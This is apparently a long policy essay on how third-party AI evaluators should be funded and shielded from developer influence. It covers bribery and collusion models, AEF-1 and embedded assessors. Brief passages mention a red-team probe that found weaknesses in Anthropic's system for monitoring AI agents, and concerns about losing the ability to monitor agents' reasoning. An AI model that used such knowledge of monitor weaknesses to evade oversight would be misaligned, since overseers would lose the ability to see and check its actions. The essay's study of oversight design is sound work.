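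About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator took its harshest steps, such as cutting off electricity, in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

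The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants outside the scheme. Capping these readings reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of breaking the rules. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

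### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant in the new scheme got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and each part would not have made sense alone. Without random assignment, plants would still look for a lenient auditor even if a pool paid the fee. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, or pass part of the fee back to the client.

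There is limited evidence on the separate effects of two parts of the scheme, accuracy pay and re-checks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the new scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump elsewhere. That suggests the money mattered, but this is a comparison over time, so something else that changed at the new year could explain the jump. The re-checks probably had their own effect too, because at plants outside the scheme, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise visit.

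We can learn little about high fees from the experiment, because the typical auditor who switched to honest work made slightly less profit than before. The new fee was almost twice the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high, which fits the earlier point that a high fee alone doesn't deter lying.

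An overseer of AI evaluations could copy the central fund and the fixed fee quite easily. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do the same standard job. If only three organisations can test a model, its developer can build relationships with all three. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning about a client is costly, as in financial auditing.

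Two other conditions of the Gujarat experiment may not hold for AI audits. First, a second opinion on whether safety procedures are adequate is not a good test of the first opinion, whereas a second reading of the same chimney tests the first reading fairly well. Second, the Gujarat regulator could penalise plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them. If an AI overseer could only publish audit reports, more honest reports would do less to change a developer's behaviour.

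### Five possible payers

The table compares the parties that could pay an AI evaluator. The column on leniency leaves out bribes, which a developer could offer no matter who pays the evaluator.

| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | What the evaluator gains by leniency | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Renewals and other business, worth 6 million in the invented example | The developer |
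| Pooled levy | The fund's administrator, ideally by lot | Nothing from one report, unless developers control the fund | All the developers that contribute |
| Donors | The evaluator picks its projects, but the developer must agree to access | Continued access to the developer's models | The donors |
| Government | A public agency | Official favour, if the government wants quick releases | Taxpayers |
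| Insurer | The insurer | Favour with an insurer that wants to sell more policies, though claims may cost that insurer more | The developer through premiums, the insurer through claims |

A *pooled levy* collects money from all developers and pays evaluators from the common fund. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose such a fund, run by an independent body, for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They suggest judging any such arrangement by who can fire the evaluators and who pays their pensions. Their model is bank supervision, in which the state or a levy on banks pays the supervisor. They contrast it with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that signed off on the energy company Enron's books while Enron paid it millions. The firm did not survive Enron's collapse.

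In the invented example, a pool that assigns work without regard to past reports removes the 6 million in renewals from the evaluator's calculation. The evaluator then loses 2 million by staying silent and gains nothing. But the 8 million gap calculated earlier remains, so the overseer still needs re-checks or penalties to prevent bribery.

Developers as a group may prefer lenient evaluators, so if they hold a majority on the pool's board, they could use it to reward leniency in every evaluator the pool pays. If contributions are voluntary, each developer can also threaten to withdraw its share. With four equal contributors, that share is a quarter of the evaluators' income.

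Rosenbacke and colleagues would nevertheless begin with a contract between companies and turn it into law later. They point out that bank supervision in New York started this way. Before the United States had a central bank, the city's clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published the results and expelled banks that failed the examination. A voluntary fund may be the only kind available at first, but the banks had a reason to stay in the clearing house that AI companies lack, because each bank stood to lose money if another collapsed.

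An evaluator funded by *donors* can refuse the developer's money altogether. METR, a prominent evaluator, has secured $71 million in commitments this way, but less prominent evaluators may find it harder. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes the funding of independent assessors as brittle and unsustainable, and warns that many of them are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

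Donors also have preferences that can bias an evaluator. Someone who gives money out of fear of AI may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones, which gives an evaluator that knows this a reason to favor alarming findings. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring ones. An evaluator can reduce both risks by taking long grants from several donors and publishing their names. Donor funding is also difficult to expand as the number of models grows, because developers don't pay for the evaluations.

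*Government* funding is steadier, and an agency can require access instead of asking for it. But even a supervisor that is independent of the company it oversees may fail to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate test within the wider Gujarat project, in which recently retired staff of the regulator made extra inspections. Visits rose from about two to four per plant each year, and the regulator cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues think that too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat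 of punishment.

Whoever pays, the overseer has to set a price that covers the work. Gujarat's auditors competed on price until the usual fee no longer covered an honest audit. The same could happen if a fund awarded AI evaluations to the lowest bidder, since an evaluator that skips half the tests can bid less. Dave and colleagues note that third-party AI evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover payment that depends on results, access to models and when an evaluator should withdraw.

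### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Several American proposals would let government-licensed private organisations certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations to audit their risk management. Connecticut has passed a law that sets up a pilot with up to five such organisations, and a certificate from one of them would help a company in court. Supporters argue that these organisations understand the technology better than officials do and that competition will keep their standards high.

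*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these plans. Competition in Gujarat rewarded auditors for being cheap and lenient, which supports the objection. The essay instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety loses its own money when claims arrive.

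Suppose an insurer charges a premium of 5 million to cover a model with an undiscovered fault, and the fault has a one-in-ten chance of causing claims of 200 million. If the insurer accepts the developer's word, it loses 15 million on average, so it has good reason to hire a strict evaluator and take the findings seriously. An evaluator paid by the developer, by contrast, gains 4 million by keeping quiet about the same fault.

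A post on the institute's blog, LawAI, gives a further reason to involve insurers. An insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that would not be worthwhile for any one of them. Similarly, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but has no reason to count their benefit when deciding how much to spend. An insurer that covers most of the street does count it, because it would have to pay if the fire spread.

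The insurer's incentive weakens once the policy has a limit. If the policy in the example pays out at most 30 million, the expected claim falls to 3 million, and the insurer profits from selling a 5 million policy on a dangerous model. An insurer with only 30 million in assets would have the same incentive even if its policy had no limit. The harms people worry about most from advanced AI could cost more than any private insurer could pay. Insurers also have no financial reason to care about harm for which nobody can successfully sue.

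The more immediate difficulty is that insurers lack information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern them or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Without this information, they can't charge careless customers more. Insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to price the risk but did little to reduce it, and CSIS notes that even after those 20 years they had not built the means to verify their customers' security.

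Contrary to the institute, a piece in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, so independent verification must come before an insurance market can develop. If that is right, insurance cannot replace independent evaluators. It could still usefully change who hires them, but the developer could bribe the insurer's evaluator just as it could bribe a regulator's.

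AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked governments for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If a law required developers to have insurance, they might therefore find few insurers willing to sell it, or only policies with low coverage limits.

A government could provide the insurance itself. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory public programme for models whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run, which Trout recommends calculating from the computing power used. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, so a corrupt evaluator would have less to misreport. But a developer that made its model safer without using less computing power would pay the same fee, so the programme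 would still need honest evaluations to reward safety improvements.

### Paying for vigilance

An overseer that controls the evaluator's pay must still decide what to pay for. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) warns that rewarding evaluators for each fault they find can destroy the market for good evaluators. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whatever earns more.

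The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good testing tools. Auditors who invest have some chance of catching an unsafe company but lose money unless the government helps, while those who don't invest catch none and break even. Companies know which kind of auditor they face before deciding how to behave, but the government can't tell the two kinds apart. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and others are safe only when they face an auditor who has invested.

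Bova calls rewards for catching unsafe behaviour *Adversarial Incentives*. These rewards stop working once companies adapt to them. Suppose that good tools cost an auditor 1 million per audit and that the government pays 3 million for each unsafe company caught. Companies that expect a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses 1 million. Auditors then stop buying the tools, so companies stop being careful. The reward fails because it doesn't pay auditors for deterrence, which is the most useful thing a good auditor does.

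Bova recommends *Vigilant Incentives* instead. The government pays every auditor unless it finds evidence that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. With the same illustrative figures, a good auditor receives 3 million whether or not it catches anyone and keeps 2 million after paying for its tools. A poor auditor saves the cost of the tools, but companies take advantage of it and behave unsafely. If the government uncovers more than a third of these misses, the poor auditor's average income falls below 2 million and buying the tools becomes the better choice.

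The government therefore needs its own way to discover what auditors missed, and Bova says it must keep a strong capacity to monitor the AI market. The result also depends on whether companies can see how good their auditor is. The benefits weaken when the model has only about 10 AI companies, which is closer to the number that build the most advanced systems. Having only about 10 auditors makes no difference.

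The model covers effort and does not include bribes. Vigilance pay also helps against bribery, since an evaluator with a large payment at stake has more to lose from exposure, but it can be expensive. In the invented example, the overseer would have to pay 80 million per evaluation to make every bribe fail if the probability of exposure is 10%, and 5 million if it is 20%. At 20%, a bonus of 1 million for well-founded adverse reports would also make every bribe fail, and the overseer would pay it only when the evaluator found a fault.

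The two kinds of payment can work together. A small bonus makes it costly for the evaluator to hide a fault it has already found, while vigilance pay covers the cost of looking even when developers have become careful and there are few faults to find. Vigilance pay also works for small evaluators that can't afford large fines, because the overseer can withhold payment instead of collecting a fine.

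However, an evaluator that loses its payment for a missed fault, but not for a false alarm, will be tempted to fail any system it has doubts about. Gujarat's accuracy pay is a better pattern because it depended on how well an auditor's readings matched a second set of measurements, not on how high they were. Even an unbiased evaluator can slow down harmless work. Bova finds that stronger deterrence often delays companies whose systems pose little risk, and that a government setting the payments in advance will probably not know which systems those are.

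## Closing off influence that does not come as a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still have a lot to lose by criticising it. METR, for example, accepts no pay for its risk assessments but needs companies to give it access to their models. A developer can also offer an assessor a job, control what the evaluator publishes, set a short deadline or befriend the evaluator's staff. Some assessors and donors own shares that a favourable report would make more valuable. Paying the evaluator from a neutral fund removes none of these influences.

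### Future access to models

Fear of losing access works like fear of losing a contract renewal. Suppose a nonprofit evaluator wins $5 million in grants because it can test a developer's unreleased models, and an adverse report would cut its chance of another invitation from 90% to 40%. Reporting a fault then costs it $2.5 million on average, more than the $2 million it risks by hiding one. The bonus needed to stop an open bribe in the invented example would rise from $8 million to $10.5 million.

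This kind of pressure is hard to see because it mostly affects what evaluators leave out. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies it covered on capabilities or safety, though customers and regulators would find such comparisons useful. METR stands by its conclusions, and it may have had other reasons for caution, since companies that allow different levels of access are hard to compare fairly. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time.

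Guaranteed access works better here than disclosure, which does little because every evaluator would have to disclose the same dependence on developers for access. For example, a licence could entitle an evaluator to test every major model for three years, whatever it reports. Only the overseer could end the arrangement, and only for listed reasons such as a security breach. A developer would therefore have to keep giving access to an evaluator it considers incompetent until the overseer agreed to end the arrangement. The guarantee also weakens towards the end of the three years unless the overseer, rather than the developer, decides who continues.

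Researchers who test public models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The paper cites calls for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. This is difficult for developers because someone looking for a way to misuse a model may claim to be a researcher.

### Jobs, shares and business ties

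A job offer can cost the developer far less than 4 million, the smallest bribe in the invented example, because the job goes to one assessor while most of the penalty falls on her organisation. Suppose she earns $200,000 a year and the developer hints at a job that pays $800,000. If exposure would cost her $1 million in lost earnings, a one-in-ten chance of exposure costs her $100,000 on average. The higher salary would make up for that within two months. The developer need not mention the report, because she can work out that a harsh one could hurt her application.

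A *cooling-off period* closes this channel by barring assessors from working for the developer for a year or two after an assessment. If one in five would otherwise have taken the better job, a two-year ban costs assessors an average of $240,000 each, more than a year's salary. Evaluators would have to raise pay or lose staff. A cheaper rule would require assessors to report any job talks at once and leave the assessment, but this depends on their honesty.

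*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests cooling-off periods as a way to protect trade secrets. A contract written only for that purpose might stop an assessor from joining a competitor but leave her free to join the company she has just assessed.

Shares in a developer can influence an evaluator without any agreement. If a bad report lowered the developer's share price by 1%, an assessor with $50,000 in shares would lose $500, but a donor with $1 billion in shares would lose $10 million. The donor therefore has much more reason to care about the report, and the evaluator may worry about offending the donor. An evaluator can easily forbid its staff to hold such shares, but refusing every donor who holds them could leave it short of money. It might instead publish its donors' holdings and limit how much it accepts from each.

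Similar limits can apply to business with developers. If an evaluator earns 20 million a year, capping income from any one developer at 10% limits the loss a developer can threaten to 2 million. That equals the average loss from exposure in the invented example, so the threat of lost business would no longer outweigh the risk of exposure. But an evaluator needs at least ten clients to stay under such a cap, and few companies build the most advanced models. A large consulting firm could meet the cap easily even if its evaluation team depended on a single developer for all its work, so the cap should apply to the team as well as the firm.

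### Publication and deadlines

Evaluators need publications to attract donors and staff, so permission to publish is valuable to them. A developer can reward an evaluator for a mild draft by approving it quickly and allowing it to include the most interesting data.

METR's review of the pace of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, shows both the reach and the limits of this power. METR worked with internal data and interviewed staff for about eleven weeks. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's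 statement that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The criticism of the risk report was published, so Anthropic evidently didn't use its right to remove every unwelcome finding. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement and can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to.

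Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. Readers would then know about important gaps, but the evidence in METR's review would probably still have been withheld, because McCandlish's reasons concern sensitive information. Under a stronger rule, the overseer would receive the full report and settle disputes over redactions. It would need staff who understand the evidence and can keep it secret.

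A developer can also use time as a reward, by giving a friendly evaluator early access and a demanding one only the last few days before release. Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance each day of finding a particular fault. Its chance of finding the fault is 34% in four days, 41% in five days and 88% in 20 days. A developer that cuts the time therefore makes a clean report more likely without asking anyone to lie.

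The overseer can set a minimum number of working days for the evaluation, start counting only once the evaluator's access works, and forbid release until those days have passed. If each day of delay costs the developer $500,000, extending the evaluation from five days to 20 costs it $7.5 million. That may be reasonable for a major new model but excessive for a minor update, so the overseer also needs a rule for telling the two apart.

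### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes its own rules on evaluator independence, AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The first version dates from 2025, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz as the standard's first author. According to NPR, Stosz chairs the Forum and is head of governance at Transluce. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff also contributed. Some of the people who wrote the standard therefore work for organisations that it governs.

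AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical blog post, quotes or describes these provisions on independence:

- Section 2.2: the system provider, meaning the developer under evaluation, did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.4: the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
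- Section 2.4(3): the evaluator must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it.
- Section 2.4(5): the evaluator must answer whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Section 2.2 limits the relationship itself, while the other three provisions concern disclosure. Disclosure is easy and helps readers decide how far to trust a report. The assessor can still hope for a job and the donor still owns the shares, but disclosure may lead readers to check the report more carefully, making them more likely to expose a false one.

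### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a post of 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman began with the people and money behind the Forum. He traced links between AI companies, billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Staff also move between these organisations. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce. He asks whether the public would trust evaluators of oil companies if those evaluators had similar ties to the oil industry.

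These links are evidence of possible influence, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim to show that they changed any particular finding. He says his argument is about the structure and whether the public can trust it, not individuals' intentions. He expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former AI company employees have sold their shares. Either step would reduce the financial conflict but wouldn't remove friendships or the prospect of future jobs.

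After that post, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He responded on 3 December with a list of its gaps.

Bak-Coleman's criticism on employment is right about the checklist. The word "simultaneously" in section 2.4(5) leaves out people who recently left a developer, recently advised one or are waiting for a job offer from one. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's November review of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was correct because the question doesn't cover job talks.

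But he goes too far in saying that such an evaluator would still count as independent. A pending job offer is clearly a potential conflict of interest, so the general duty in section 2.4 should cover it. His source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR did make them public. The duty is still weak because evaluators must decide for themselves what counts as a conflict when no specific question prompts them, and because disclosing the talks doesn't remove the person from the assessment.

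The wording of section 2.2 also supports Bak-Coleman's criticism about competitors. It rules out control by the company under evaluation but not by a competitor, which might prefer a harsh report. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. He acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control. An investment alone doesn't breach section 2.2, even if the company under evaluation makes it.

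Family and donors raise a similar problem. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gave his shares in a developer to his sister. The evaluator's father invested in the developer, and the evaluator's organisation depends on the father's charity. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch these ties, and he objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general duty could cover both cases, but in practice that depends on the evaluator's judgement and, for donors, on whether the evaluator knows what they own.

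Bak-Coleman's strongest criticism is that AEF-1 cannot deal with future access. An evaluator can satisfy every provision quoted above and still fear that the developer won't invite it back. The developer controls access, so no checklist question would remove that fear, and the remedy has to bind the developer.

### Terms for evaluators who work inside a developer

The Forum went further in an open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed. It sets out five conditions:

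1. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions are limited to specific interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
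4. Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings or reasonable methods, and evaluators have funding that will continue if they produce such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The ban on ownership and governance covers all the leading AI companies, so it fills much of the gap on competitors that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. The ban on other significant business would probably exclude Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The protection against retaliation explicitly covers lawsuits and lost funding, but it doesn't expressly give evaluators the right to return for the next assessment, the protection they would need most.

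Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A senior employee at the developer would be accountable for responding, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. They argue that a government body should eventually hear the worst cases if the company fails to act.

The main argument for embedding is that short visits miss too much. Charnock and colleagues report that the Hugging Face investigators, during their six days at OpenAI, could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Even a modest increase in access can help. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

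But people who share an office for a year make friends, accept explanations they would once have questioned, and may not want to embarrass a colleague. The only sign of this form of capture may be that the reports gradually soften. Suppose that a visiting evaluator finds 40% of serious faults and reports them all, while an embedded one finds 80%. The embedded evaluator reports more faults unless familiarity leads it to hide over half of what it finds. This comparison overstates the benefit of embedding if the hidden faults are the worst ones, or if readers trust an embedded evaluator's clean report more than a visitor's.

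*Rotation*, or replacing evaluators at fixed intervals, limits familiarity. Charnock and colleagues discuss it as a protection against capture, but the Forum's letter doesn't mention it. The drawback is that evaluators take their knowledge of the company with them when they leave. If a newcomer needs three months to learn how a company works, that learning takes up a quarter of a one-year stay but only an eighth of a two-year stay. A team of six could replace one person every four months, so that everyone stays for two years and most of the team always knows the company.

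Replacing individuals breaks up friendships but leaves their organisation just as dependent on the developer's goodwill. Replacing the whole organisation addresses both problems, provided the developer has no say in which one comes next or returns, but it is much harder because so few organisations can do the work. Rotation alone did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat, where they faced a three-year limit at each plant but the plants still chose and paid them.

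A cheaper protection is to have colleagues who have never worked at the developer review each draft. They can ask why a serious problem in the notes became a minor one in the report. However, they need access to the notes, so more people learn the developer's secrets. They also work for the same organisation, so they share its interest in keeping the developer happy. Combining this review with rotation still seems better than giving up the access that embedding provides, particularly if the overseer also guarantees that access.

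### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed was partly about contact with evaluators. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

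Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three fired researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

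In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also described a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter covered. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and the statement doesn't identify the information or who received it.

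Both accounts could be partly true. If the researchers gave an evaluator something that OpenAI's policies protected, the company could see the dismissals as enforcing its rules while the researchers saw them as punishment for doing their jobs. Outsiders don't know what information was at issue, so the dispute doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes contact with evaluators. Korbak and Balesni also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

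Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they don't know which conversations could get them fired. The three researchers, who are not neutral witnesses, said their dismissals had already had this effect on former colleagues. The Forum's letter calls for candid conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators.

An overseer could require developers to write down in advance what employees may share with an evaluator, and to give the overseer a written explanation whenever they punish an employee in a case that involves such contact. Developers would lose some control over their secrets and some privacy in employment disputes, but employees would know what they were allowed to say before they spoke.

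## Having a second layer check the first

In the invented example, a false report has a one in ten chance of being exposed. Exposing false reports usually requires re-checks like those in Gujarat, but a developer that can bribe an evaluator can also try to bribe the checker.

A re-check also has to test the same version of the system as the original evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends tying each finding to one version and recording its components, permitted uses and operating conditions. If a checker finds a fault in an updated model, nobody can tell whether the evaluator lied or the update caused the fault. The overseer should therefore require the developer to keep a frozen copy of the tested version, and the evaluator to keep its logs, until the period for re-checks ends.

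### The price of the checker's silence

Suppose the evaluator has taken a bribe and the overseer happens to choose the evaluator's report for a re-check. The checker finds the hidden fault. If she reports it, the developer loses 100 million and the evaluator loses 20 million. Instead she offers to confirm the clean report for 10 million, and the developer pays.

If the developer can count on such a deal, its expected cost of exposure falls from 10 million to 1 million, because it now has a one-in-ten chance of paying 10 million rather than losing 100 million. The checker's silence also protects the evaluator, which removes the evaluator's expected loss of 2 million. The developer can then offer the evaluator up to 29 million instead of 20 million. The evaluator used to want at least 4 million but now has no reason to refuse a much smaller sum. The bonus needed to stop the first bribe rises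 from 8 million to 14.5 million.

If the developer can bribe the checker to stay silent, a penalty deters the developer only up to the size of the bribe. Raising the penalty from 100 million to 1 billion would add no deterrence if the checker would still accept 10 million.

The checker would probably charge more, because she knows what the developer stands to lose. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found a similar effect in a model of a manager who can bribe his auditor. A harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. In the invented example, the developer would pay the checker up to 100 million, and the evaluator might add the 20 million it stands to lose. If the checker also values a dollar of bribe money at fifty cents, the overseer would have to promise her 60 million for exposing a false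 report.

The overseer could take that reward out of the developer's penalty, but such a large reward makes a different fraud profitable. The evaluator could deliberately pass a faulty model so that the checker could expose it. The checker would collect 60 million and secretly pay the evaluator 40 million. That would more than cover the evaluator's loss of 20 million and leave the checker with 20 million. Large rewards for checkers are therefore risky unless the overseer can also make it hard for checkers and evaluators to collude.

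### When a third layer helps

The bribe a checker demands depends on what she risks by lying. Suppose an honest third layer repeats a quarter of the re-checks that confirm a clean report, and a checker caught lying loses 20 million. Her expected loss is 5 million, so she raises her price by 10 million, to 20 million. Bribing her is also worth less to the developer, because it still has a one-in-four chance of losing 100 million. The developer's expected cost when it first considers a bribe rises from 1 million to 4.5 million. That is still less than half of the 10 million it would face if the second layer were honest.

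If the third layer repeats enough of the second layer's confirmations, bribing the checker stops being worthwhile. Her silence saves the developer and the evaluator a combined 37.5 million, and she asks for that full amount when the third layer repeats about 69% of the confirmations. Above that rate, she asks for more than her silence saves them, so the original penalties apply in full. Because the second layer checks only one report in ten, the third layer would have to repeat about seven evaluations in every hundred.

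An overseer with access to honest checkers could also have them check the evaluators' reports directly, and checking ten reports in every hundred would have the same effect. Compared with that, the extra layer needs three fewer honest checks per hundred reports but adds ten ordinary ones, so it is worth having only if an honest check costs more than about three times as much as an ordinary one. It might if the overseer fully trusted only a few government specialists.

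Adding a third layer that can also be bribed achieves very little. If its members also charge 10 million for silence, the developer's expected cost rises by only 250,000.

Economists have studied the same problem in large firms. Mookherjee describes a model by Calvo and Wellisz in which a firm can keep adding layers of supervisors without limit, as long as workers don't know when they will be checked. If they do know, they work only while someone is watching, and the owner's time limits the size of the firm. Supervisors in this model need an incentive to work but always report honestly.

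Datta added collusion to a model of this kind. In his model, the firm detects collusion when reports from successive layers disagree. Disagreements become less likely as the firm adds layers, so collusion limits its size. In a model by Tsumagari, supervisors have overlapping responsibilities and the firm compares their reports with their neighbours'. That firm can grow wider without collusion limiting its size. Both results favour having few layers in an evaluation scheme.

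### Internal auditors, external auditors and which reports to check

Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model compares two kinds of auditor that shareholders can use to check a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude with him, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. Under the best contract, shareholders may rely on the internal auditors and send in external ones at random.

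For AI, the developer's own testers are the obvious internal auditors. It is less clear who would count as an external auditor, because the model assumes that external auditors are honest. An outside evaluator that needs the developer's permission for its next project may behave more like the model's internal auditor, even if it has its own offices and funding. An overseer that treats every outside evaluator as incorruptible would be applying the model's conclusion where its main assumption may not hold.

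The overseer must also keep the re-checks going. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that if nobody can commit to auditing in advance, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud. When a scheme works, the re-checks find nothing year after year, and an overseer short of money starts to see them as waste. Evaluators who expect the overseer to cut the re-checks can then go back to selling passes. A law or contract could set a minimum rate of re-checks and require the overseer to publish how many it carried out.

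In a later article, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) send a second supervisor only when the first has cleared the person under scrutiny. This makes sense for bribery because a developer pays for passes, not adverse reports. If one model in four deserves an adverse report, the rule avoids a quarter of the re-checks. Developers still need a way to appeal adverse reports, particularly if the evaluator earns a bonus for them.

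Less valuable passes can be re-checked less often. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a similar choice for an agency that checks benefit claims. In their model, a false claim stops paying once the chance of an audit reaches the payment divided by the penalty. The same rule gives the 30% calculated earlier for the invented example, but if a pass for a minor update were worth 6 million, it would need only a 6% chance of an honest re-check.

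Das and colleagues also find that, under certain assumptions, the agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after it has seen the claims. An overseer might therefore announce its rates in advance. But the model has a very large number of small claimants, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems. It also assumes that an audit always detects a false claim, so it doesn't account for bribed checkers.

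### Checkers who don't know their place in the queue

Kofman and Lawarrée's 1996 article drops the assumption that anybody is honest. A principal hires two supervisors who would both take a bribe and who can each prove what they found. If one clears the agent and the other doesn't, the principal rewards the supervisor with proof and punishes the other.

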